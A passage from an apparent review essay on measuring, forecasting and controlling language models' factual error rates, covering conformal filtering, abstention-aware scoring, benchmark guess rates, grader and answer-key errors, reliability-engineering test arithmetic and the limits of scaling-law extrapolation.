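| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting topics) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

Temperature has this effect because it changes the scores. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and calibration has set a rule of keeping every option above 15%. All three stay in the set. Halving the temperature changes the probabilities to about 66%, 24% and 11%, so the same rule drops the third option, even though the ranking of the options hasn't changed.

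Doula and Mühlhäuser restored the target in nearly all cases by calibrating under all 12 combinations of settings and using the most cautious threshold. This method returned larger sets of options, and it protects only against settings that the operator has tried. The experiment didn't test deleting claims from long answers, so the size of the drop may not carry over to that use, but the cause does carry over because any filter that compares scores with a fixed threshold is sensitive to changes in how the model produces those scores.

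Reweighting can help when the questions change but the model doesn't. The operator gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. Noh and colleagues calibrated their filter on easy medical questions and tested it on hard ones. With an 80% target, it succeeded on 65% to 77% of answers, depending on the risk group. Reweighting raised this to 75% to 84%. With a 90% target, reweighting raised the range from 82–88% to 89–94%. In two of the three groups, the reweighted filter also removed many more claims. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar method that compares prompts by meaning. When the subject changed on the exam benchmark MMLU, this method came closer to the target than the standard one.

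Reweighting needs examples of the new questions, but not checked answers to them. It assumes that the calibration set contains some similar questions, and that the chance of a wrong answer to such questions hasn't changed. A hospital could use it when its mix of patients changes. It wouldn't help if new research changed the recommended drug doses, because answers giving the old doses would still be marked correct in the calibration set.

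### What the operator controls

Conformal filtering gives an operator more control than telling a model to be careful, because the operator can cap the average error rate at, say, 10%, even if the model is poorly calibrated. This guarantee assumes that new questions are exchangeable with those used to set the filtering threshold. The operator can't choose how much text survives, but can estimate it by filtering checked answers that weren't used to set the threshold. The operator can't tell from those answers whether future questions will be similar, so someone has to keep checking samples of new answers once the system is in use.

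## How predictability and control are tested

Operators who check samples of new answers and developers who compare two models both have to decide how to score the answers. The usual score is accuracy, which treats "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues proved that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, because at least one answer must have some chance of being right and an abstention never earns credit.

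The researchers then looked at ten tests from four influential leaderboards. Only WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users from 1 to 10, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. A score of 3 or 4 means the reply doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 means it is fair but has problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Humanity's Last Exam, another of the ten, reports calibration error beside accuracy, but that doesn't replace a penalty for errors, because a model that got every question wrong and always stated 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

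### Stating the penalty

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose the open rubric, a question that comes with its own scoring rule. To test whether open rubrics would encourage developers to reduce errors, they ran four models on SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions in February 2026, with and without a consistency check. In the check, the model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. The system returns the first answer if they agree and abstains otherwise.

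In the table, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. Each cell gives the average score without the check and then with it.

| Model | Rule unstated, L = 0 (accuracy) | Rule unstated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
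| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy by between 3 and 13 points, so a developer who wanted a high place on a leaderboard would leave it out. Most users would be worse off without it. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of questions each model got wrong. For GPT-5, the check cut this share from about 44% to 14%, while the share of right answers fell only from 49% to 42%.

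When the prompt stated the rule, the check improved every score, even with no penalty for errors (L = 0). The improvement at L = 0 is less impressive because the researchers used a different check there. Abstaining made no sense without a penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers, which gained it one or two points. At L = 1, the original check helped whether or not the prompt stated the rule. The penalty therefore makes the check worth adopting.

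Stating the penalty also lets the model adapt to it. Without the check, GPT-5 scored 0.05 under a penalty it hadn't been told about and 0.18 when the prompt stated the same penalty. A stated rule also makes accuracy comparisons fairer. In a separate run with no stated rule, o4-mini was more accurate than the more cautious GPT-5-mini, at 20.6% to 16.0%. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%.

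The table also gives a rough idea of how often these models repeat their errors. When the rule was not stated, about a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 survived the check, because the model classified its second answer as agreeing with the first. For Claude Opus 4.5, about two thirds survived. That model had already declined to answer about a third of the questions, so its remaining wrong answers may have been higher-confidence ones.

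The models failed to control their error rates at higher penalties. Without the check, all four scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, so a model that never answered would have scored higher. A negative score means that more than a quarter of a model's answers were wrong at L = 3, where the threshold is 75%, and more than a tenth at L = 9. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

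Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so a test with an unstated rule is closer to ordinary use. A model that responds well to a stated penalty might still fail to infer that a question about an elevator's load limit calls for more caution than one about the meaning of an acronym. Their three categories also exclude hedged answers such as "I would guess 1912", which some users would find more helpful than a flat claim or a refusal.

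### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, it found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to the test's difficult questions. The firm used an AI agent to generate the original questions from academic and industry sources.

The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Each model answers each question once, without web search or other tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, compares each answer with the answer key and marks it correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted.

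Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a guess rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In October, the firm reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These guess rates count only the questions a model didn't get right, so they are higher than the share of all answers that are wrong. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right, the highest accuracy on the list, and had a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 12 in every 100 answers were wrong. That is 12 of the 21 questions it didn't get right, a guess rate of about 57%, but only 12 of the 91 it got either right or wrong, or about 13%. Reading the guess rate as the share of false answers would overestimate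 the errors by a factor of more than four.

The guess rate sets an upper limit on the overall error rate, so Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to at most 4% of the questions, however few it got right. The guess rate also depends on the model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11% at high reasoning effort, but the leaderboard lists it as 4% at medium effort. This fits the earlier finding that training models to reason at length can make them abstain less, though two figures from single runs are weak evidence.

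Results are harder to compare over time because the test can change. In September, Artificial Analysis reported in *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) that the guess rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. In October, the firm announced a new version of the test, which removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones, and corrected ambiguous or wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's guess rate on the new version was 59% in November, but comparing this with GPT-6 Astra's 51% on the old one can't show whether the newer model guesses more.

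Dropping easy questions affects some error rates more than others. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 15 wrong, and abstains on the other 15. If the testers remove 40 easy questions that it got right, its accuracy falls from 70% to 50% and its overall error rate rises from 15% to 25%. Its guess rate stays at 50%, because it still answered 15 of the 30 questions it didn't get right. Adding or correcting questions can change all three rates.

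Artificial Analysis also includes the guess rate in its overall Intelligence Index, where developers will notice it. AA-Omniscience contributes up to 15 points to the index, 10 for accuracy and 5 for a low guess rate. A model that gets 70% of the questions right and abstains on the rest earns 12 points. If it guessed on the rest and got a fifth of those right, its accuracy would rise to 76%, but it would earn only 7.6 points. Kalai and colleagues wanted the main scoreboards to stop rewarding guesses, and this scoring comes close to that. Another knowledge test in the index, HLE-Diamond, still scores accuracy alone, even though its prompt asks the model for a confidence score.

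### One try or sixteen

Asking each question once can't distinguish a model that reliably knows 97% of the answers from one that has a 97% chance of getting each question right. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this difference with 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The tasks form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, word order or layout but require the same skill.

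The researchers ran each task six times on 18 models. From the results they estimated the chance that a model would get all four tasks in a family right on four tries each, or 16 out of 16:

∏_j C(c_j, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here c_j is the number of right answers in six runs of task j, and C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from n. The measure is strict, since one wrong answer in a family's 24 runs lowers its score from 1 to 5/15, or 1/3.

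The five best models got 96% to 98% of the tasks right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on this stricter measure. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, the figure would be 0.97^16, or about 61%. The models did better than that because their errors were concentrated in certain families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, which is useful for deciding where to trust these models. Yet each of the top five got at least one try right in every family.

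*Humanity's First Exam* is weak evidence about factual recall because more than half of its tasks include an image, and many of the others involve sorting, spelling or following instructions. The researchers also kept a task only if at least one of several models had failed it during development, so the results overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Individual volunteers solved 90.8% of the original tasks in the final set, although the researchers had removed tasks that fewer than three of four people could solve. There is no figure for people given 16 tries.

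Rabanser and colleagues found similar inconsistency in agents that use tools. They ran each task five times and scored consistency as

C = (1/T) · Σ_t (2p_t − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p_t is the share of runs in which the agent completed task t. A task that the agent always completes or always fails scores 1. Four successes in five score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04. Consistency was low for all 15 models, even though the researchers had set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it. The remaining variation can come from tiny rounding differences in the servers' arithmetic, which depend on how busy the servers are. An operator therefore can't make a model repeatable just by turning off the deliberate randomness. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because a larger model knows more ways to attempt a task.

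The researchers also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, and divided each agent's accuracy on the rewordings by its accuracy on the originals. Some models lost much more accuracy than others, and the newest models were only modestly better. Most models coped well when tools were made to fail on purpose, so rewording a task could hurt performance more than breaking a tool.

This ratio compares averages, so it can miss some of the damage. Suppose an agent completes tasks 1 to 80 in their original wording and tasks 21 to 100 in the new wording. The ratio is a perfect 1, but the result changed on 40 of the 100 tasks. Kelly and colleagues' measure would detect this, since it requires success on every version of the same task. For factual questions, neither kind of consistency is enough by itself, because a model can repeat the same false answer every time.

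### When the grader or the answer key is wrong

The reported error rate for a single model can change within hours. Fortune (2026) found that on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the company's announcement first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2% and later as 2%. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%, so the new model's rate went from about a third of the old one's to about a fifth. OpenAI told Fortune that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available model's performance.

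Small rates are especially sensitive to grading mistakes. Let e be the true error rate, s the share of wrong answers that the grader marks wrong, and f the share of right answers that it also marks wrong. The measured rate is

m = s·e + f·(1 − e)

The table assumes a fairly good grader, which catches 95% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 2% of right ones.

| True error rate | Measured error rate | Share of reported errors that are really right answers |
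|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.6% | 8% |
| 5% | 6.7% | 29% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 68% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 95% |

This grader is adequate for a model that is wrong a fifth of the time, but it can hardly distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. It also makes progress look smaller. If a developer halves the true rate from 2% to 1%, the measured rate falls by only about a quarter, from 3.9% to 2.9%.

Someone who knows s and f can correct the result:

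e = (m − f) / (s − f)

At low rates, however, the correction needs very precise values. If the measured rate is 2.9%, s is 95%, and f is between 1% and 3%, the true rate could be from zero to about 2%.

Estimating both f and s requires rechecking a sample of the answers marked right as well as those marked wrong. Kelly and colleagues graded the answers with Gemini 3.1 Pro and had Claude Fable 5.2 audit the ones it marked wrong. The audit flagged 3% of these as possibly correct, or about 0.3% of all responses, which suggests that f was small. It didn't cover the answers marked right, so it can't be used to estimate s.

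A low s makes a model look more accurate than it is. If a grader misses 30% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one, a true error rate of 10% appears as 7%. Graders can easily miss errors in long answers, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models sometimes mark long, incorrect maths solutions as correct. A grader may also favour models related to it. Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies to reduce this bias in some of its tests of professional work, but AA-Omniscience uses only one grader, from OpenAI. Comparing a short answer with a key leaves less room for this bias than judging a whole report.

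Even a perfect grader will mark some answers wrongly if the answer key is wrong. After setting aside the tasks that people found hard, Kelly and colleagues removed 115 of the remaining 251 families because of problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong answers in the key, or variants that changed the task. The questions were meant to be elementary, so answer keys for specialist subjects probably need at least as much checking.

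Selecting questions that models fail raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose 2% of a large pool of questions have wrong keys, and a model gets 5% of the sound questions wrong. If the test's designers keep only the questions on which the model is marked wrong, about 29% of those will have wrong keys, because they keep nearly all the faulty questions but only a few of the sound ones. A benchmark built this way needs a thorough audit before anyone can use it to measure a low error rate. Correcting faults in a benchmark can also change its results substantially. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty airline tasks from τ-bench, accuracy rose significantly for all the agents, but consistency did not reliably improve.

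### Questions and answers unlike those in real use

Test designers prefer hard questions because easy ones don't separate good models from better ones. This makes a test's error rate a poor forecast of the rate ordinary customers will see. Suppose a model gets 1% of common questions and 30% of obscure ones wrong. Its error rate is 27.1% on a test where 90% of the questions are obscure, but 3.9% for a company whose customers ask common questions 90% of the time. The company could calculate the 3.9% figure from the error rate for each kind of question and its own mix of questions, but not from a single published score.

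Tests can also underestimate how often models make factual errors in use. Test designers usually remove unanswerable questions like those in *AbstentionBench* because they can't write an ordinary answer key for them. The tests then miss the answers that a model that never abstains will make up when real users ask such questions. The lack of web search in AA-Omniscience has the opposite effect, making error rates look higher than they are for the many people who use models that can look things up.

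Long answers cause a different problem, since a model can reduce its share of false claims by saying less. If a patient asks which drugs are dangerous to combine with a prescription, a reply that correctly names three and omits a fourth has an error rate of zero, but it may leave the patient worse off than a reply that names all four and gets the year of a study wrong. The biographies left after conformal filtering had the same weakness, because the filter's guarantee did not account for the information removed.

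Some newer tests do penalise omissions. One is GDP.pdf, which Artificial Analysis runs on 100 tasks about long professional documents. It has 1,275 criteria, and a reply passes only if it meets every one that applies to its task. GPT-6 Astra passed on 31% of attempts. But the judge receives only the task, the reply and one criterion at a time, not the source document, so it will probably miss a false statement that no criterion covers.

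Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work with 120 tasks, checks for both omissions and hallucinations. Each document has to meet every criterion, and judges also compare it with the source documents. If they find a serious hallucination, the document gets no credit, however complete it is. The pass rate is closer to what a law firm cares about than a simple error rate, but it doesn't show whether a failed document was false or just incomplete. A firm would need separate figures to decide whether its lawyers should check for hallucinations or omissions.

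### Testing a forecast

To test predictability, a forecaster has to commit to a predicted error rate before anyone measures the actual one, because even a perfectly measured error rate shows only how often a model was wrong. The forecast should specify the model, its settings, the source of the questions, the grader and which error rate it concerns. It should also include an interval, such as 3% to 7% with 90% confidence. Ideally, someone other than the forecaster should do the grading.

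One success proves little, because an interval from 0% to 100% never fails. A standard way to score intervals rewards narrow ones and penalises misses:

S = (u − l) + (2/α) · max(l − x, 0) + (2/α) · max(x − u, 0)

Here l and u are the ends of the interval, x is the measured rate, and α is the permitted chance that x falls outside the interval, which is 0.1 for a 90% interval. Lower scores are better. An interval of 3% to 7% scores 4 if the measured rate is 5%, and 4 + 20 × 1, or 24, if it is 8%. An interval of 0% to 50% scores 50 even when it contains the measured rate. Over many forecasts, about 90% of the 90% intervals should contain the measured rate.

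The forecaster should also beat a simple rule, such as assuming that a new model will score the same as the previous one. For the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, that rule would have been off by four percentage points on accuracy and 41 points on the guess rate. A good forecast of the guess rate would therefore be much more valuable than a good forecast of accuracy, which may improve little on the simple rule.

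Some researchers have carried out parts of this test. OpenAI published its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol before releasing the model, but the estimates covered forbidden content, not factual errors. Zhang and colleagues forecast relative hallucination rates, and Smith and colleagues used their formula to forecast the recall of DeepSeek V4 Pro. But both teams published their forecasts with the results, so readers can't confirm that the forecasts came first.

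### Testing control

A test of control starts with several target error rates. For each one, the operator fixes the system's settings, runs it on new questions, and records the coverage and the achieved error rate among answers. A system with perfect control follows the diagonal in a plot of achieved rates against targets. A second curve, of coverage against the target, shows how much coverage is lost with each reduction in errors. The table gives invented results for two systems.

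| Target error rate | System A: achieved (coverage) | System B: achieved (coverage) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% (88%) | 6.1% (71%) |
| 5% | 4.9% (74%) | 5.8% (69%) |
| 2% | 2.1% (51%) | 5.6% (66%) |
| 1% | 1.3% (33%) | 5.5% (64%) |

In the table, System B's error rate hardly changes with the target, so an operator who needed 2% couldn't get it. A test at the 10% target alone would miss this and make System B look safer than System A. System A follows the target closely until 1%, where its error rate exceeds the target by nearly a third. Its coverage also falls to 33% at that setting, which might be too low for a customer service line but not for a tool that drafts answers for experts.

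Researchers working on conformal filtering often run tests of this kind because their methods start from a target. Mohri and Hashimoto, for example, compared the achieved share of error-free answers with the target and with the share of claims removed. Kalai and colleagues ran a partial version of such a test on SimpleQA, using models without a filter. They plotted abstention against four stated thresholds, and the negative scores at the two strictest thresholds show that error rates there exceeded the limit.

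If the test questions come from the same collection as the calibration examples, the test shows only that the method works on questions like those it was calibrated on. Terven and colleagues ran a harder test by applying their selector to NQ-Open without recalibrating it, and the measured error rates were well over the limit.

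## From scaling laws to engineering assurance

Even if a developer accurately forecasts its model's error rate and confirms the forecast with a fair test, a hospital that buys the model still needs grounds to believe that errors will stay below a stated limit for its own staff and questions, including after software updates. Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and cars have had to provide such grounds for decades, and some researchers are now adapting the engineers' methods to AI.

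### What reliability engineers ask for

Pan and colleagues require a failure definition, an operating envelope and documented evidence, which together they call a reliability triangle. The claim "our assistant is 99% reliable" includes none of these. A hypothetical hospital could define a failure as a reply that gives a wrong dose or leaves out a dangerous interaction. The envelope could be questions in English from ward nurses about adult patients, put to one named model that searches the March edition of the hospital's drug guide. The evidence could be 3,000 graded replies from a trial, plus a fresh sample each week. The National Research Council made a similar demand of ordinary software in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), arguing that no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

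If the hospital loads the June edition of the guide, part of the evidence no longer applies, even though the model is unchanged. Pan and colleagues want the operator to record every such change and retest whatever it affects. This is a lot of work for anyone whose supplier replaces the model every few months, but it seems justified, because a change of settings alone was enough to break a 90% conformal guarantee.

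The claim has to cover the whole system. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, a technician accepts it, and the repair goes wrong, although no single component appears to have failed. A test of the model's factual recall would not detect this failure. Engineers look for such problems with failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways a system can fail and the causes, warning signs and controls for each. For made-up claims, the warning signs include missing citations and contradictions with the sources, and one control is to gather the evidence before writing the answer.

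Pan and colleagues also count a right answer as a failure if the model reached it through invalid reasoning. This makes sense when the same reasoning could produce a wrong answer next time. But they acknowledge that the reasoning a model writes out may not be what produced its answer, which makes this criterion hard to apply.

Once a system is in use, its operator needs to record how much people use it as well as how often it fails. The Air Canada and Deloitte cases show how errors reach the public, but we can't calculate an error rate from them because nobody published how many answers the tools had produced. Such records also need careful analysis. Pan and colleagues studied 479 reports of test cars in California leaving self-driving mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's reports per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but the variance of its monthly counts was about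 twice what independent events would produce. After allowing for this, the researchers could not distinguish Waymo's trend from no change. If a chatbot's errors come in clusters, its operator could likewise mistake random variation for improvement.

None of the paper's three case studies involves a language model, so its plan for assurance has not yet been carried out on one.

### Four properties from safety-critical industries

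Rabanser and colleagues looked for what aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control have in common, and arrived at four properties.

| Property | Question for an AI agent | Example from industry |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does it behave the same way each time under the same conditions? | Flight-critical software must give the same output for the same input |
| Robustness | Does it get worse gradually when conditions change? | Manufacturers test aircraft sensors in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration |
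| Predictability | Can it recognise when it is likely to fail? | Nuclear engineers model thousands of possible failures |
| Safety | How bad are the failures that do happen? | Aviation engineers assign explicit probabilities to each class of risk |

They measure safety as

1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

where a violation is a breach of a rule, such as refunding the wrong amount, and its severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that breaks a rule on 4% of tasks with an average severity of 0.5 scores 0.98. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall average, because an agent that is catastrophic 1% of the time could otherwise still look good. The score has a milder form of the same weakness. One violation of the highest severity counts as much as four of the lowest, even if it does a thousand times the damage.

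They found that over 24 months of releases, models became substantially more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. They suggest that an organisation set minimum scores before it moves an agent from a trial into regular use, much as an aircraft needs certification before it enters service. They don't propose specific minimums, since these depend on the job, but they advise stricter requirements for more autonomous agents. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable if it works alone.

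Suppose a model gets 1% of its answers wrong and staff catch nine in ten of the errors. Customers then receive one wrong answer in every 1,000. If the company removes the staff, the model's error rate has to fall to 0.1% to keep customers as safe as before. This calculation depends on the share of errors the staff catch, which is missing from Deloitte's letters.

### How many error-free answers are enough

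Suppose the hospital wants to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its assistant's answers are wrong. If each answer independently has a chance p of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in n answers is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this formula to flight software at NASA in 1993. The chance of no errors at all is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, a tester chooses n so that this chance is at most 5% when p is at the limit:

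(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If all n answers are right, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. The last column of the table assumes that a person takes five minutes to check each answer.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free answers needed | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 |
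| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 25,000 |

These are numbers of answers, so a tester needs 5,000 questions to get 3,000 answers from a model that abstains 40% of the time. If the model makes one error, the tester can still support the 1-in-1,000 limit but needs about 4,700 answers. With five errors, the tester needs about 10,500.

The error-free test often rejects good systems. A model with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000 comfortably meets the hospital's requirement but has only a 22% chance of giving 3,000 right answers in a row. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a true error rate of about 1 in 58,000. A bad system can also pass if the developer tests enough versions. If a developer tests 14 versions, each with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, there is about an even chance that at least one passes.

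The arithmetic holds only if the answers are independent. If the hospital's 3,000 questions are 300 facts in ten wordings each, and the model gets every wording of a fact either right or wrong, the test contains only 300 independent trials. A perfect result would then support a limit of 1 in 100. The test questions must also resemble the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warned that engineers had no method for using a program's measured reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another.

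Generating 300,000 answers now costs little, but one person would need about 14 working years to check them. Butler and Finelli had already noted that the length of a test includes the time needed to decide whether each output is correct. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so the trustworthiness of the checking procedure had become a more important source of doubt. Automatic graders raise the same doubt, because their mistakes can outnumber the errors they are meant to count.

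Model updates also limit the time available to collect evidence. A service that gives 10,000 answers a day takes a month to produce 300,000. If its supplier changes the model every month, the evidence will be out of date at about the time it is complete.

### Targets that no test can reach

Butler and Finelli considered far stricter targets than these. If a flight system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, one copy runs for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure is still 114 years.

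A chatbot doesn't need to match the failure rates people quote from aviation, which are also easy to misread. Littlewood and Strigini give the requirement for civil transport aeroplanes as fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, but add that this excludes software faults. They wrote in 2011 that certifiers accepted another kind of evidence for software, and that this evidence was insufficient. Aviation engineers had therefore never shown by testing that their software could meet the target.

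Littlewood and Strigini later wrote that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show about software, although the 1993 papers are sometimes read that way. They said the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for tests. Butler and Finelli's figures support this. To meet the same target, a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, while a system that handles one input a day needs only 1.3 years if each test takes a tenth of a second. Chatbots are closer to the second case, since a developer can put many questions to many copies at once. For most factual questions, an ordinary testing budget is enough to check whether the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000.

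The papers' findings on extrapolation matter more for scaling laws. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers developed reliability growth models, which fit a curve to a program's failure rate as programmers remove its bugs. They hoped to forecast the final version's reliability without lengthy testing. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as the programmers removed six bugs. A straight line fitted the logarithms of the rates well. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take an average of 340,000 years. Nobody could therefore confirm that the program had reached the target, even if the line were exactly right.

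Littlewood and Strigini found a similar pattern in the failure records of a command and control system. Total testing time was about 22 times the system's estimated mean time to failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. The bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

### Whether a scaling law can replace the tests

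A mechanical engineer, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out, can to some extent choose how reliable a part will be while designing it, and a software designer mostly can't. Scaling laws seem to give the developers of language models that missing ability. If recall depends on a model's size and on how common a topic is, a developer could choose a size that meets the hospital's limit. The full argument has four premises:

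1. The law fits the data.
2. It holds for the questions that the deployed system will receive.
3. Its predictions are tight enough for the limit in question.
4. A limit on the average error rate is a limit on the harm.

Smith and colleagues don't make this argument, and they recommend retrieval for rare topics. A model supplier could still base the argument on their results.

The first premise is partly true. The recall formula explains 60% of the variation in scores, but the scores come from only 16 models and 24 topics. The published standard errors also treat every score as independent, and Smith and colleagues warn that the true uncertainty is larger. Reliability growth models had the same difficulty, since no single one worked in all circumstances. Littlewood and Strigini's remedy was to compare each model's earlier predictions with what happened later, and to trust only the models that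 had predicted well for the product in question. By that standard, the recall formula can't be trusted yet, because it forecast DeepSeek V4 Pro's average well but missed GPT-OSS 120B's by 0.36.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a software standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements made during development, such as measurements of a program's structure. According to the standard, the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

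The second premise fails for most deployments. The formula describes how well a bare model lists English-language references in response to one particular prompt. The hospital's nurses ask about doses, and their assistant searches a drug guide. The assistant's errors will depend on whether the search finds the right page and whether the model reads it correctly, not on how many papers OpenAlex lists. Air Canada's rules on bereavement fares had no such count. The developer's training choices also matter, because two models with equal recall can differ greatly in how often they guess.

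### How tight the predictions are

Suppose a topic needs a recall quality of at least 0.9 and the formula predicts exactly 0.9. For the highest predictions, actual scores scatter around the predicted score with a standard deviation of 0.20. If that scatter followed a bell curve, an operator could be 95% confident only that the score would be above about 0.57.

If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, the share it gets right in a sample of four also has a standard deviation of 0.20. Some of the scatter in the study comes from scoring only about ten references per topic, so the formula's forecast is somewhat more informative than a four-question test. Still, for a single topic, it is no more informative than a handful of graded answers, and the hospital needs about 3,000.

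The formula also lacks data at the high predicted scores that assurance requires. For the 16 models used in the fit, no prediction on any topic was as high as 0.9. Smith and colleagues expect the scatter to shrink as scores approach the maximum, which is reasonable because a score can't go above 1, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

Their most striking extrapolation shows the problem. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarest topic, where DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, scored only 0.43. Anyone can repeat the calculation from the published formula. A quality of 0.90 corresponds to a sum of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, inside the logistic function, and the topic has 32 works, so

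log₁₀ P = (2.20 + 5.19 − 0.46 × log₁₀ 32) / 1.48 = 4.52

With P in billions, this is about 33 trillion parameters. The published coefficients have only two decimal places, but restoring the missing digits would raise the answer to about 35 trillion at most, so rounding doesn't explain the difference. The next table shows how the answer changes when the coefficient for size moves by its standard error of 0.09 and the others stay the same.

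| Basis for the estimate | Parameters needed for a quality of 0.90 |
|---|---|
| Estimate by Smith and colleagues | about 50 trillion |
| Published coefficients | 33 trillion |
| Size coefficient one standard error higher | 18 trillion |
| Size coefficient one standard error lower | 66 trillion |

This range shows that the number of parameters is known only very roughly. The curve is nearly flat at the top, so a small change in quality corresponds to a very large change in size. At 50 trillion parameters, the published formula gives a quality of 0.92, hardly different from 0.90. The range is not a proper confidence interval, which would require varying all three coefficients together and accounting for the repeated use of the same models and topics.

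By the same formula, a stricter target of 0.99 quality on this topic would take an unrealistic number of parameters, about 1,400 trillion. Even a model that large might fall short, because the formula assumes that every topic's score can approach 1, which may not hold here. OpenAlex lists only 32 works on the subject, so a model asked for ten references has to recall nearly a third of them, and an accurate reference to a neighbouring topic gets only half credit. The estimate is good evidence that making models larger is an inefficient way to fix errors on rare topics, but it would be a poor basis for deciding how large a model to build.

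### Equal error rates, unequal harm

The fourth premise would be doubtful even if the formula were perfect. Pan and colleagues point out that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic. Suppose two models are each wrong once in 100 answers. Each of the first model's errors costs $10 to fix, so its expected cost is 10 cents per answer. The second model's errors also cost $10 each, except for one error in 100, which costs $100,000. Its expected cost is about $10 per answer, roughly 100 times as much at the same error rate.

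Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, looked for such differences in 21 open models. Each model answered 10,000 questions in eight subjects, including law, biology and finance. Pairs of language models then rated every reply on a scale from 0, for a correct answer, to 4, for confident invention. Wang summarised each model's ratings with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(M ≥ m) = a − b·m

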